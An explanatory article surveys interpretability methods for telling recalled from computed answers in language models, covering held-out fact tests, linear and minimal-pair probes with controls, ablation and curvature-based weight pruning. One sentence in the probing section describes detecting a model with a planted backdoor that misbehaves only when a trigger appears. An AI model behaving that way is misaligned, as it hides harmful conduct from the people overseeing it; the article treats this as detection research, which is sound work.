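# Telling a recalled answer from a computed answer inside a language model

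## What it means to recall or compute an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When it answers a question correctly, it may have stored the answer in training and retrieved it (a recalled answer), or it may have formed the answer by combining the parts of the question (a computed answer). The two look the same in the output, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to tell them apart by reading and altering the numbers a model produces while it runs. The difference matters because a procedure that worked once will probably work again, whereas a stored answer is very little evidence of how the model will do on the next question.

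A model could answer the question "What is the capital of the country where Lyon is?" by going from Lyon to France and then from France to Paris. France is then an intermediate value between the question and the answer. But Lyon and Paris appear together in a great deal of text, so a model could just as well have stored a direct link from "capital" and "Lyon" to "Paris" and answer without using France.

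Another example is a two-step sum, such as finding a when b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, built thousands of puzzles of this type, with random letters, digits and signs. A model could compute the answer by adding 2 and 3, keeping the 5, and adding 1, or it could recall the 6 directly. Recall is plausible because three digits allow at most 1,000 combinations, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers can easily store a table of 1,000 rows. If each digit becomes a three-digit number, the table needs 729 million rows, and recall is no longer a serious possibility.

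### How a model produces an answer

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

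residual stream after layer ℓ = residual stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Attention moves information between positions, so the last token of the question can pick up what the lower layers wrote at "Lyon". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also "feed-forward layer") transforms the information at each position separately, and much of the fact retrieval seems to happen there. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations.

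After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. To produce the next token, the model runs again with the new token added to the end of the text.

Within one pass, results travel only from lower layers to higher ones. If "France" first appears in the residual stream at layer 20, whatever turns France into Paris has to sit above layer 20. A model that stored "the capital of France is Paris" only in its lower layers would hold both facts but could not chain them. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, found support for this picture in measurements of how much models can store, which fit the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to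 answer two-hop questions in one pass.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, removes that need. Once the model has written "France", the next pass starts at the first layer with France already in the text. The answer may not have come from the written steps, though, since they can be post-hoc rationalization, a justification of an answer already settled.

### Look-up, calculation and the ground between

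In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) uses look-up tables to explain the contrast. A look-up table pairs inputs with outputs, so the output is "retrieved, rather than generated". A multiplication table that runs from 1×1 to 12×12 does not contain the answer to 13×12, but a system that represents the numbers and has a procedure for combining them should be able to work it out without having seen it before. Yetman calls this representation-based processing and argues that language models do it at least some of the time, while granting that at other times they certainly just look things up.

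The multiplication table also suggests a working definition of computation as a process that gives correct answers for at least a good share of the combinations the model never saw, and of recall as one that fails on them. This definition of recall is broader than the one some researchers use. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide to evaluation, reserves "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of earlier text and warns against counting every correct recall as memorization. A model that answers "Paris" to six rewordings of the Lyon question may still be retrieving one stored link, which counts as recall here.

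In real models, the line between recall and computation is blurry. In the two-step sum, a model may have stored "2 + 3 = 5", which is common in text, and then it only computes the step of passing the result of one stored sum to the next. The capital question has to use stored facts, because nobody can derive that Lyon is in France. The model can only compute the combination of that fact with another one. Even a plain look-up takes several layers, since attention has to gather the tokens of a name before an MLP can add anything about what it names. So it makes little sense to ask whether an answer is recalled or computed without saying which parts of it are meant. Researchers who train models on deliberately false sums find the same mixture in arithmetic.

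Defenders of the look-up view also point to approximate retrieval, which falls between recall and computation. Yetman's example is a translator that has stored the French words for "cat" and "kitten" and is then given "kitty". It compares letter pairs, finds that "kitty" has most in common with "kitten", and returns *chaton*, so it handles a new word by something very like look-up. Yetman replies that the stored letter patterns are themselves representations, so the translator is not a counterexample to the representational account. That may settle the philosophical point, but an experimenter still has to consider whether a "new" question was close enough to an old one for the old answer to work.

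### Tests from the outside

Tests can reveal a lot without examining the model's internals, and the cleanest method is to withhold combinations of facts from training. *DiscoLoop* (2026) uses a strict version with two separate sets of entities, A and B. The model trains on single facts about both sets, and on some of the two-step questions that combine facts about set A. The experimenters then ask it two-step questions about set B. Because training never combined any facts about set B, a correct answer cannot be a stored two-step answer.

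Models often do badly at combining facts they know. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports results on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend is one of 100,000 individuals. For people absent from the two-step training questions, models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday when asked separately, but mostly failed to answer the combined question. The EleutherAI study also found settings in which very small models get stuck memorizing each two-step answer separately, although they would score better if they could learn to combine the facts.

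For a large commercial model nobody outside the company can withhold anything, so experimenters look for combinations too odd for anyone to have written down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked things like who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, and demanded the answer at once, with no chain of thought. The questions had enough possible answers that always guessing the commonest one would score under 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which practically name the person already. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions right, against 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. (Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this and puts a small chance on some hidden reasoning having inflated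 the result.)

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) addressed the Lyon-to-Paris problem directly in *ImplicitHop*. They chained real facts from the database Wikidata, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and excluded every chain in which the database links two non-neighbouring entities. They scored each model only on chains for which it had answered every individual fact correctly. With reasoning off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, the same models combined two of them every time. So the models had the rules for combining facts but often failed to apply them to facts from memory.

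Such failures may not be evidence of recall. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts. The models could not combine two made-up facts, but could combine a made-up fact with a natural one. Models apparently handle facts learned late in training differently from facts they have seen in many contexts, so a test that uses only made-up facts will make them look worse at combining facts than they are.

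An experimenter can also change a familiar question slightly so that the right answer changes. A model that relies on recall should keep giving the old answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models of the time on altered versions of well-known logic puzzles, and all of them were prone to reproduce the reasoning that fitted the original. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real entities in documents with fictitious ones. Every model did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the swap. When the answers stayed the same, the effect ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point gain.

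The altered-question test in Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, deserves a closer look, because it starts from exactly the ambiguous cases. The study covers 11 languages and three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, built by training Qwen2.5 models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues collected the grade-school maths problems that a model could solve with an empty reasoning block, in at least one of ten attempts. Had it computed those answers silently, or did it have them from training? They changed one number in each problem and counted how often the model still gave the old answer. Separately, they reworded and reordered each problem, keeping every number, and counted how often the model was still right. Results for the largest model in four of the languages:

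| Language | Old answer after a number changed, no written reasoning | Same, with written reasoning | Right answer after rewording, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% |
| German | 31% | 18% | 86% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% |

Across models and languages, the old answer appeared about 30% of the time without written reasoning, and less often with it. Accuracy on reworded problems was typically above 70%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute.

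That is plausible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. The edit test counts only old answers, so a model that gives a new wrong answer to the changed problem passes, even though it has neither recalled nor correctly computed anything. According to a check by another model, about 10% of the edits also left the right answer unchanged, so a model that computed every answer correctly would still give the old answer about 10% of the time. Some of the apparent recall is therefore an artefact, and pooling ten attempts per problem probably inflates it further. The rewording test keeps all the numbers, so a model could still recall an answer it had stored under those numbers.

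Rewording a question can also change it too much. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewords 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an "indirect" version, which describes the key person or thing by a property or event instead of naming it. The study's premise is that a model working purely by reasoning would score no lower on the reworded questions. That is fair for paraphrases, but the indirect version adds a step, because the model must also work out who or what is being described. The experiments on combining facts show that models often fail at one added step, so a lower score on the indirect version could be due to recall or to the question being harder.

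The most direct evidence of memory that doesn't require looking inside a model comes from giving it only part of a question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. The end of a maths problem can't be deduced from its beginning, so the text of the problems Qwen completed was in its training data, a defect known as contamination.

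Even this does not show where the answer came from. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the model restores the missing words of the question and then writes out a full solution. It has plainly recalled the question, but it may have either recalled the solution too or worked it out from the restored question.

Even a clever behavioural test cannot show by itself how a model reached an answer. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations. Yetman gives the example of a driver, Maha, who has to collect the children from school, starting from a place she has never set out from before. She arrives with them, but she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of always turning right that happens to lead to the school. A language model can also follow a rule that happens to give the right answer. Suppose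 it is asked for the capital of the country a city is in, and it names the best-known city in that part of the world. This rule correctly gives Paris for Lyon and Tokyo for Osaka, and it would pass a held-out test made up of such cities. For Izmir it gives Istanbul, but the capital of Turkey is Ankara. An experimenter who thinks of Izmir can catch this rule, but other rules that nobody thought of could still pass the test.

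### Present, used, formed

Examining a model's internals helps only if the question is clear, and the research mixes up three questions that need separate answers: whether a given value is present in the activations, whether the model uses it to reach the answer, and how the value formed.

Presence is the easiest to establish. If a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can predict "France" from the activations over the Lyon question, then France is decodable there. This satisfies Yetman's condition that an internal state must carry information about something to count as a representation. The condition is easy to meet, because nearly everything in a network correlates with something else. Yetman also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These further conditions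 concern use, and testing them requires interfering with the model, for example by deleting or replacing the value and checking whether the answer changes.

Studies commonly find information inside a model that the model does not use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the model correctly retrieved the middle entity of a two-step question (France in the Lyon example), but its higher layers often did not use it.

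Formation is the hardest to settle, and Yetman's conditions do not directly address it. Suppose a probe finds a 5 while a model works on b = 2 + 3, a = 1 + b, and changing the 5 to a 7 turns the final 6 into an 8. The 5 is present and the model uses it, but it may still have come from a stored table of one-digit sums. With the Lyon question, the intermediate value can even appear after the answer. A model that goes directly from Lyon to Paris may have "France" in its activations a few layers later simply because it associates Paris with France, and a probe at that depth would detect "France" even though the model did not use it to reach Paris.

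## Reading values from activations with probes

Probing is the simplest way to look for an intermediate value inside a model, because it doesn't change the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to around 2015, when researchers trained small classifiers to predict grammatical properties from word vectors. Researchers now use the same procedure to look for intermediate values such as the 5 in a two-step sum or France in a question about Lyon.

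### Training a probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model represents France while processing "The capital of the country where Lyon is located is". The experimenter runs the model on several hundred similar prompts about different cities, saves the residual stream at one layer and token, such as layer 20 and the last token, and labels each saved vector with the city's country. The experimenter then trains a classifier on part of the data to predict the country from the vector, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the country can be decoded.

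Barez and colleagues write a linear probe as

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities (or does nothing, if the probe predicts a quantity). For a yes/no label, W is a single list of weights w, and the formula becomes

P(France) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the w and b that give the correct labels high probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) is typical: its probe minimises

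−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label) + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of examples and the second term is a penalty on large weights, with a strength α that the experimenter tunes.

A difference-of-means probe needs no such search. It averages the activations for each label and subtracts:

u = (mean of h over the France questions) − (mean of h over the others)

score = u·h

In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers and the countries are France and Japan. The probes are trained on the first four cities.

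| City | Activation | Difference-of-means score | P(France), linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | (4, 1) | 11 | 0.88 |
| Lille | (6, 3) | 15 | 0.88 |
| Osaka | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.12 |
| Kobe | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.12 |
| Nice (held out) | (5, 1) | 14 | 0.95 |
| Nagoya (held out) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.27 |

The French mean is (5, 2) and the Japanese mean is (2, 3), so u = (3, −1). The midpoint between the two average scores is 8, and both held-out cities fall on the correct side of it. The linear probe in the last column has w = (1, −1) and b = −1. It subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the variation they share (both rise by 2 from Lyon to Lille, and again from Osaka to Kobe). A difference of means does not correct for this shared variation, but it can still work well. Barez and colleagues describe its use on a model with a planted fault that made it misbehave only when a trigger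 appeared in the prompt. The researchers took the means from the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the resulting score ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one over 99% of the time.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels perfectly, and only its accuracy on held-out examples is informative. Even that accuracy can mislead if Lyon appears in both the training and held-out data, because the probe can memorise that Lyon goes with France. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes for facts about pairs of numbers, keeps both orderings of a pair on the same side of the split, although a single number can still appear on both sides in different pairs.

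### When the probe does the work

A model's activations over a question usually encode most of what the question says. A powerful enough probe can therefore work out anything that follows from the question, whether or not the model did. For example, given b = 2 + 3, the probe could read the 2 and the 3 from the activations and learn to add them. The experimenter would then attribute the 5 to the model when only the probe had produced it.

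Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. Nothing in the language model's training could have put this arbitrary assignment into its activations, so a probe can succeed at it only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as

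selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, and it can memorise nearly all of the nonsense labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Its errors also hint at this. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it combined two clues (the final *s* and the capital letter) that the linear probe was less able to combine.

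*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word the same label everywhere, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the best strategy is therefore pure memorisation and that the task looks nothing like real language. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to whole sentences. This is a problem here because "the country is France" is a fact about a whole question rather than a label for a single word.

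Researchers have had to adapt the control to the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the within-position shuffle.

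Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov reports the argument that only the most complex probe gives a good estimate of how much information the activations contain. But a simple probe is better for telling recall from computation, because a probe that can do the sum itself can't show whether the model did it.

### When the probe reads the question

A linear probe can do little computation itself, but it may still succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. One check is to run it on a network with random weights. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a large vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the last token. In an untrained network with 32 billion parameters, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with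 shuffled labels. Even random attention weights carry some information forward from earlier tokens. Hewitt and Liang found something similar for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy was almost the same, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

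Another check predicts the value from the question alone, without the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by training the same classifier on short strings of letters from the text. In arithmetic, the inputs are numbers, so a plain regression is enough. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) studied small transformers trained to find a digit of a number written in another base. Their probes recovered four quantities from the textbook formula with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.94 to 1.00. Regression on the three input numbers reached only 0.25 to 0.50, so these quantities were much easier to read from the activations than from the raw inputs. But probes on untrained networks also did well. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score for one quantity, and at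 most about 33% for two others.

Regression on raw numbers is a rather weak control because it has to treat each digit as a magnitude. A language model can give every digit its own direction in the activations, and a linear probe can then attach a separate weight to each. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Merin, 2026) uses a stronger control, the "copy ceiling". It encodes each input digit as ten numbers, with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0 elsewhere. The ceiling is the score the same linear probe gets when it predicts the candidate value from these numbers alone. If the activations merely hold a copy of a next to a copy of b, a probe on them can't score higher than this. A score above the ceiling means that the model has combined a and b.

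A probe can show that a model has combined two numbers without showing that it has added them. Merin gave Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, plain questions like "What is A plus B?" and probed the last token before the answer. To keep the number of labels small, the probes predicted remainders after division by 5. The probe for the sum exceeded its copy ceiling by 0.37, and the probe for the difference a − b exceeded its own by 0.46, though none of the questions asked for the difference. The model had mixed the two digits in a way that made many combinations readable, so an experimenter who had probed only for the sum would have concluded that the model had computed it.

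### When the probe finds nothing

If a probe fails to find France in the activations, the model may still have used France to get from Lyon to Paris. Merin's main experiment demonstrates this problem with the simplest possible value, a digit that the question states outright.

The work began with a failed sanity check, in which a probe at the last token of a word problem was used to predict the last digit of the largest number in the problem. Its accuracy was 40.8%, exactly the score for always guessing the most common digit. The probe was perfect on the digit's own token but at chance from three tokens later onward. Either information about the digit did not reach the end of the question, or the probe failed to detect it there.

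Merin took 77 word problems and made sets of ten copies that differed only in the last digit of one number. Most problems supplied two numbers, which gave 137 sets. Within a set, any difference between the activations at the last token must come from that digit. Subtracting the set's average from each activation removes what the copies share, such as the story, the names and the other numbers. Merin trained a linear probe on the results, calling it a minimal-pair probe, and tested how well it read the digit in kinds of problem left out of its training data. The standard probe used the same problems without the subtraction. Chance accuracy is 0.10.

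| Model | Minimal-pair probe, average | Minimal-pair probe, range over layers or loops | Standard probe | Best ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | Best ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | – | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 | 0.72–0.92 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.75–0.98 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | – |
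| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.58–0.99 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The digit is present in the activations of all four models, but the standard probe mostly can't detect it, probably because changing the digit shifts the activations much less than changing the story does. If changing a 3 to a 7 moved one number in the activation by 0.1 and changing the story moved it by 2, a probe that gets one prompt at a time would have to find the small shift under the large one. The minimal-pair probe avoids this problem because it subtracts the large shift first. In Ouro-1.4B, activations vary only 5–7% as much across the ten copies of a problem as they do across different problems.

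More training data helps only to a limited extent. Merin trained further probes on thousands of questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and for the two larger models added 40,000 from another collection. The best result, 0.52, came from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and the other layers Merin tested in that model scored 0.29 or lower. The final doubling of the data added less than 0.01 on GSM8K questions and slightly more on questions from the added collection, so probes trained on a much larger set might still read the digit better.

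The standard probe works when the prompts hardly vary. On bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?" it scored 0.96 to 1.00 at reading both numbers. Two studies of the same model can therefore report near-perfect probes or failed ones, depending on how much the wording of their prompts varies.

The minimal-pair probe needs the other versions of a question for comparison, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a single new prompt. It is unknown whether a value that a language model computes would be as faint as one it copies. In small transformers trained on a single format, Merin found no such gap for computed values.

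The same experiment makes successful probes harder to interpret. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with "43 red benches" and varied either the number or the colour. At the position where Ouro-1.4B's answer begins, the minimal-pair probe scored 0.96 to 1.00 on the number and 0.99 to 1.00 on the colour, although changing the number almost never changed the first token of the answer. If a probe can read even the colour of a bench there, a probe that finds a "computed" value may well be detecting the inputs that determine it.

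### What a probe can settle

A probe can show only that a value is present, so a failed probe doesn't establish that the value is absent. If a linear probe identifies France much more accurately than it does with an untrained network, with shuffled labels, or from the words of the question alone, then the country is decodable at that layer and token. Belinkov is still wary of absolute claims and thinks probes are better suited to relative ones, such as whether a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another.

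Reading a value with a probe does not directly show that the model uses it, even when the value is the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that set KEY1 to one word and KEY2 to another, with long stretches of filler, and then asked for KEY1. They call a wrong answer to such a question a "procedural hallucination" because the prompt fully determines the right one. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. When it named a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer still picked the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a probe on the middle layer and 2% for guessing. The last-layer rate fell to 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler. When the prompt set one key several times and asked for its first value, the rate was 35.4% with 256 tokens of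 filler and 12.4% with 512.

The paper describes such failures as a model misreporting a value it has computed, but in these tests the prompt states the value, so the probe is reading a copy. Guessing is also too easy a baseline, because the filler repeats the competing word a dozen times, while the right word appears once as the value of KEY1. A probe could exploit that difference without detecting which key the word belongs to. Still, the last layer contained enough information to identify the right word on most of these trials, even though the model wrote a different one.

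A value can also be readable at one token but affect the answer only at another. Merin tested Qwen2.5-7B on the capital question, where the model never writes the country. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on. But replacing the entire activation there with one from a question about a city in another country did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's own token, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. Probing alone would not have shown that the city's token was the one to prefer for the experiment.

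Rubin and colleagues found a gap of this kind during training. Early on, their probe located the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance when asked which sentence it was. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time, and the probe's accuracy had hardly changed. Other researchers have tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by altering that information. Belinkov compares two conflicting results. In one, adjusting activations using a probe for singular and plural improved a model's grammar. In the other, erasing properties that probes could read well did not always harm the model much.

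It is harder to tell how a value formed. Merin's best attempt uses pairs of word problems that differ in one operation: a girl with some stickers (a) either gets more or has some taken away (b), then gives others up (c). The answer is a + b − c in the addition version and a − b − c in the subtraction version. Just before Ouro-1.4B wrote the last digit of the answer, a + b was easier to read in the addition version and a − b in the subtraction version, so the probe's reading followed the operation. Merin's first form of this test failed on a case with a known answer, but a stricter form gave the same result. The signal made up less than 1% of the variation left after Merin removed the copies and the answer. It is also ambiguous, because a + b equals the answer plus c, so a model that already had the answer and a copy of c would produce the same probe reading. Even a clean result would not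 rule out recall, since readings from a model that used a stored table of sums and differences would also follow the operation.

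## Removing parts of a model to see which answers fail

To test whether a model uses a value that a probe has found, an experimenter can remove the value, or the part of the model that seems to supply it, and see which answers go wrong. Researchers call this ablation. The removed part can be a whole layer, a single neuron, a direction in the activations or some of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

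### What to put in the gap

Later layers still need an input, so an experimenter who removes a part must replace its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the part's output from some other prompt, and experimenters usually average over several such prompts because the results are noisy.

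Replacing a part's output with zero, called zero ablation, is a poor default. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains that later parts of the network may rely on the part's average output as a constant, which zero ablation removes along with the information the part carries. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It replaces a part's output with its average over sentences that have the same structure but three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

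Removing a direction from the activations takes one subtraction. If u is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

In the earlier example with two-number activations, the difference-of-means direction for France against Japan was (3, −1). Removing each activation's component along this direction turns both Lyon (4, 1) and Osaka (1, 2) into (0.7, 2.1), so no later layer can distinguish them. Both cities now score 0 on the original probe, below the midpoint of 8 between the countries, so a later layer that uses this score would treat both as Japanese.

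Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. For a prompt whose activation is a, and a partner prompt with the opposite answer and activation a′, the dose of a replacement value v is

dose = (v − midpoint of a and a′) / (½(a − a′))

A dose of +1 leaves the original value in place, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. For Lyon (score 11) with Osaka (score 1) as its partner, the doses are:

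| Replacement for Lyon's score | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 |
| Mean of the four training cities | 8 | +0.4 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.2 |
| Resampled from Osaka | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled from Lille | 15 | +1.8 |

Here zero ablation has a larger effect than a full swap to the other country, and resampling from Lille strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Ablating the same part by different methods can therefore give quite different results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that the result also depends on the measure of damage, such as accuracy or the probability of the right answer.

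The subtraction also works on weights. If W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, W′ = W − u(uᵀW) can't write anything along u on any prompt. Some experimenters instead encode the activation with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents it as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then set one feature to zero and decode the result. The decoded activation differs slightly from the original even without an edit, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares each ablation with a run that only encodes and decodes.

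### What a collapse shows

If ablating a part of a model makes accuracy on a task collapse, the model needed that part for the task. The part may have stored the answers, but it may also have helped to read the question, passed information along or kept the activations in a range that later layers can handle. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still complete their test sentences after losing any single MLP except the first. This doesn't establish that the first MLP stores the answers, because every later layer depends on its output.

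An ablation is more informative when it lowers accuracy on one task but not another. Suppose it cuts accuracy on factual questions from 80% to 30% but leaves logic puzzles at 80%. The removed part can't be something that both tasks depend on equally, such as the ability to read English. It could still be something that both tasks use, if factual questions are easier to disrupt. For example, the noise from an ablation may prevent the model from recalling an exact date but still let it choose correctly between a puzzle's two possible answers.

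If removing another part ruins the puzzles and spares the facts, facts can't just be the more fragile task. This pair of results is called a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-32B had to explain how heat ages a rubber band. With the top 5% of "language" neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When the top 5% of "physical reasoning" neurons were set to zero instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports a double dissociation between recall and reasoning.

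Even a double dissociation shows only that two tasks depend on different parts of the model. Whether one of them involves recall depends on which tasks the experimenters chose, and a model may not compute its answers to a benchmark labeled "reasoning". Experimenters need similar care when they delete text from the model's written reasoning instead of removing activations.

### Cutting the rarely used directions

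In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for memorization in the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They ranked directions in the weights by how much the model's loss (its prediction error) curves upward when the weights move along them.

A small change to the right weights can badly disrupt a model's recall of a memorized passage, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in certain directions. Each passage depends on different directions, however, so these directions look nearly flat when the loss is averaged over many texts. Suppose that, among 1,000 texts, moving along one direction raises the loss by 10 on a single memorized text and leaves the others unchanged, for an average increase of 0.01. Moving along a second direction raises the loss by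 0.5 on every text, for an average of 0.5. The second direction ranks far higher, although the first matters much more to the one text it affects. Merullo and colleagues therefore expect directions that many texts share to rank at the top and those used for memorized text to rank at the bottom.

Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W they collected the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss responds to each output. Over about 20 million tokens, they averaged two products:

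A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

Each of these matrices has a set of characteristic directions (eigenvectors), with a size for each. Pairing an input direction vⱼ of size μⱼ with an output direction uᵢ of size λᵢ gives one component of W, with

curvature = λᵢμⱼ, weight = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The edit keeps components in order of curvature, highest first, until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the weights of the rest to zero. For example, if the sizes were 3 and 1 on the output side and 4 and 1 on the input side, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first makes up 60% of that total, so the edit would zero the other three.

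Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. They chose these settings partly by testing how well the edit suppressed known memorized passages, so the fall in recitation is partly built in. The effects on other tasks say more:

| Task | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
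| Reciting historical quotes | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93% |
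| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The two TriviaQA rows are the most convincing comparison, because the main difference between them is whether the prompt includes the page with the answer. The model lost 13 points when it had to recall the fact and 4 when it could read it. The removal therefore hurt recall more than reading, and a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

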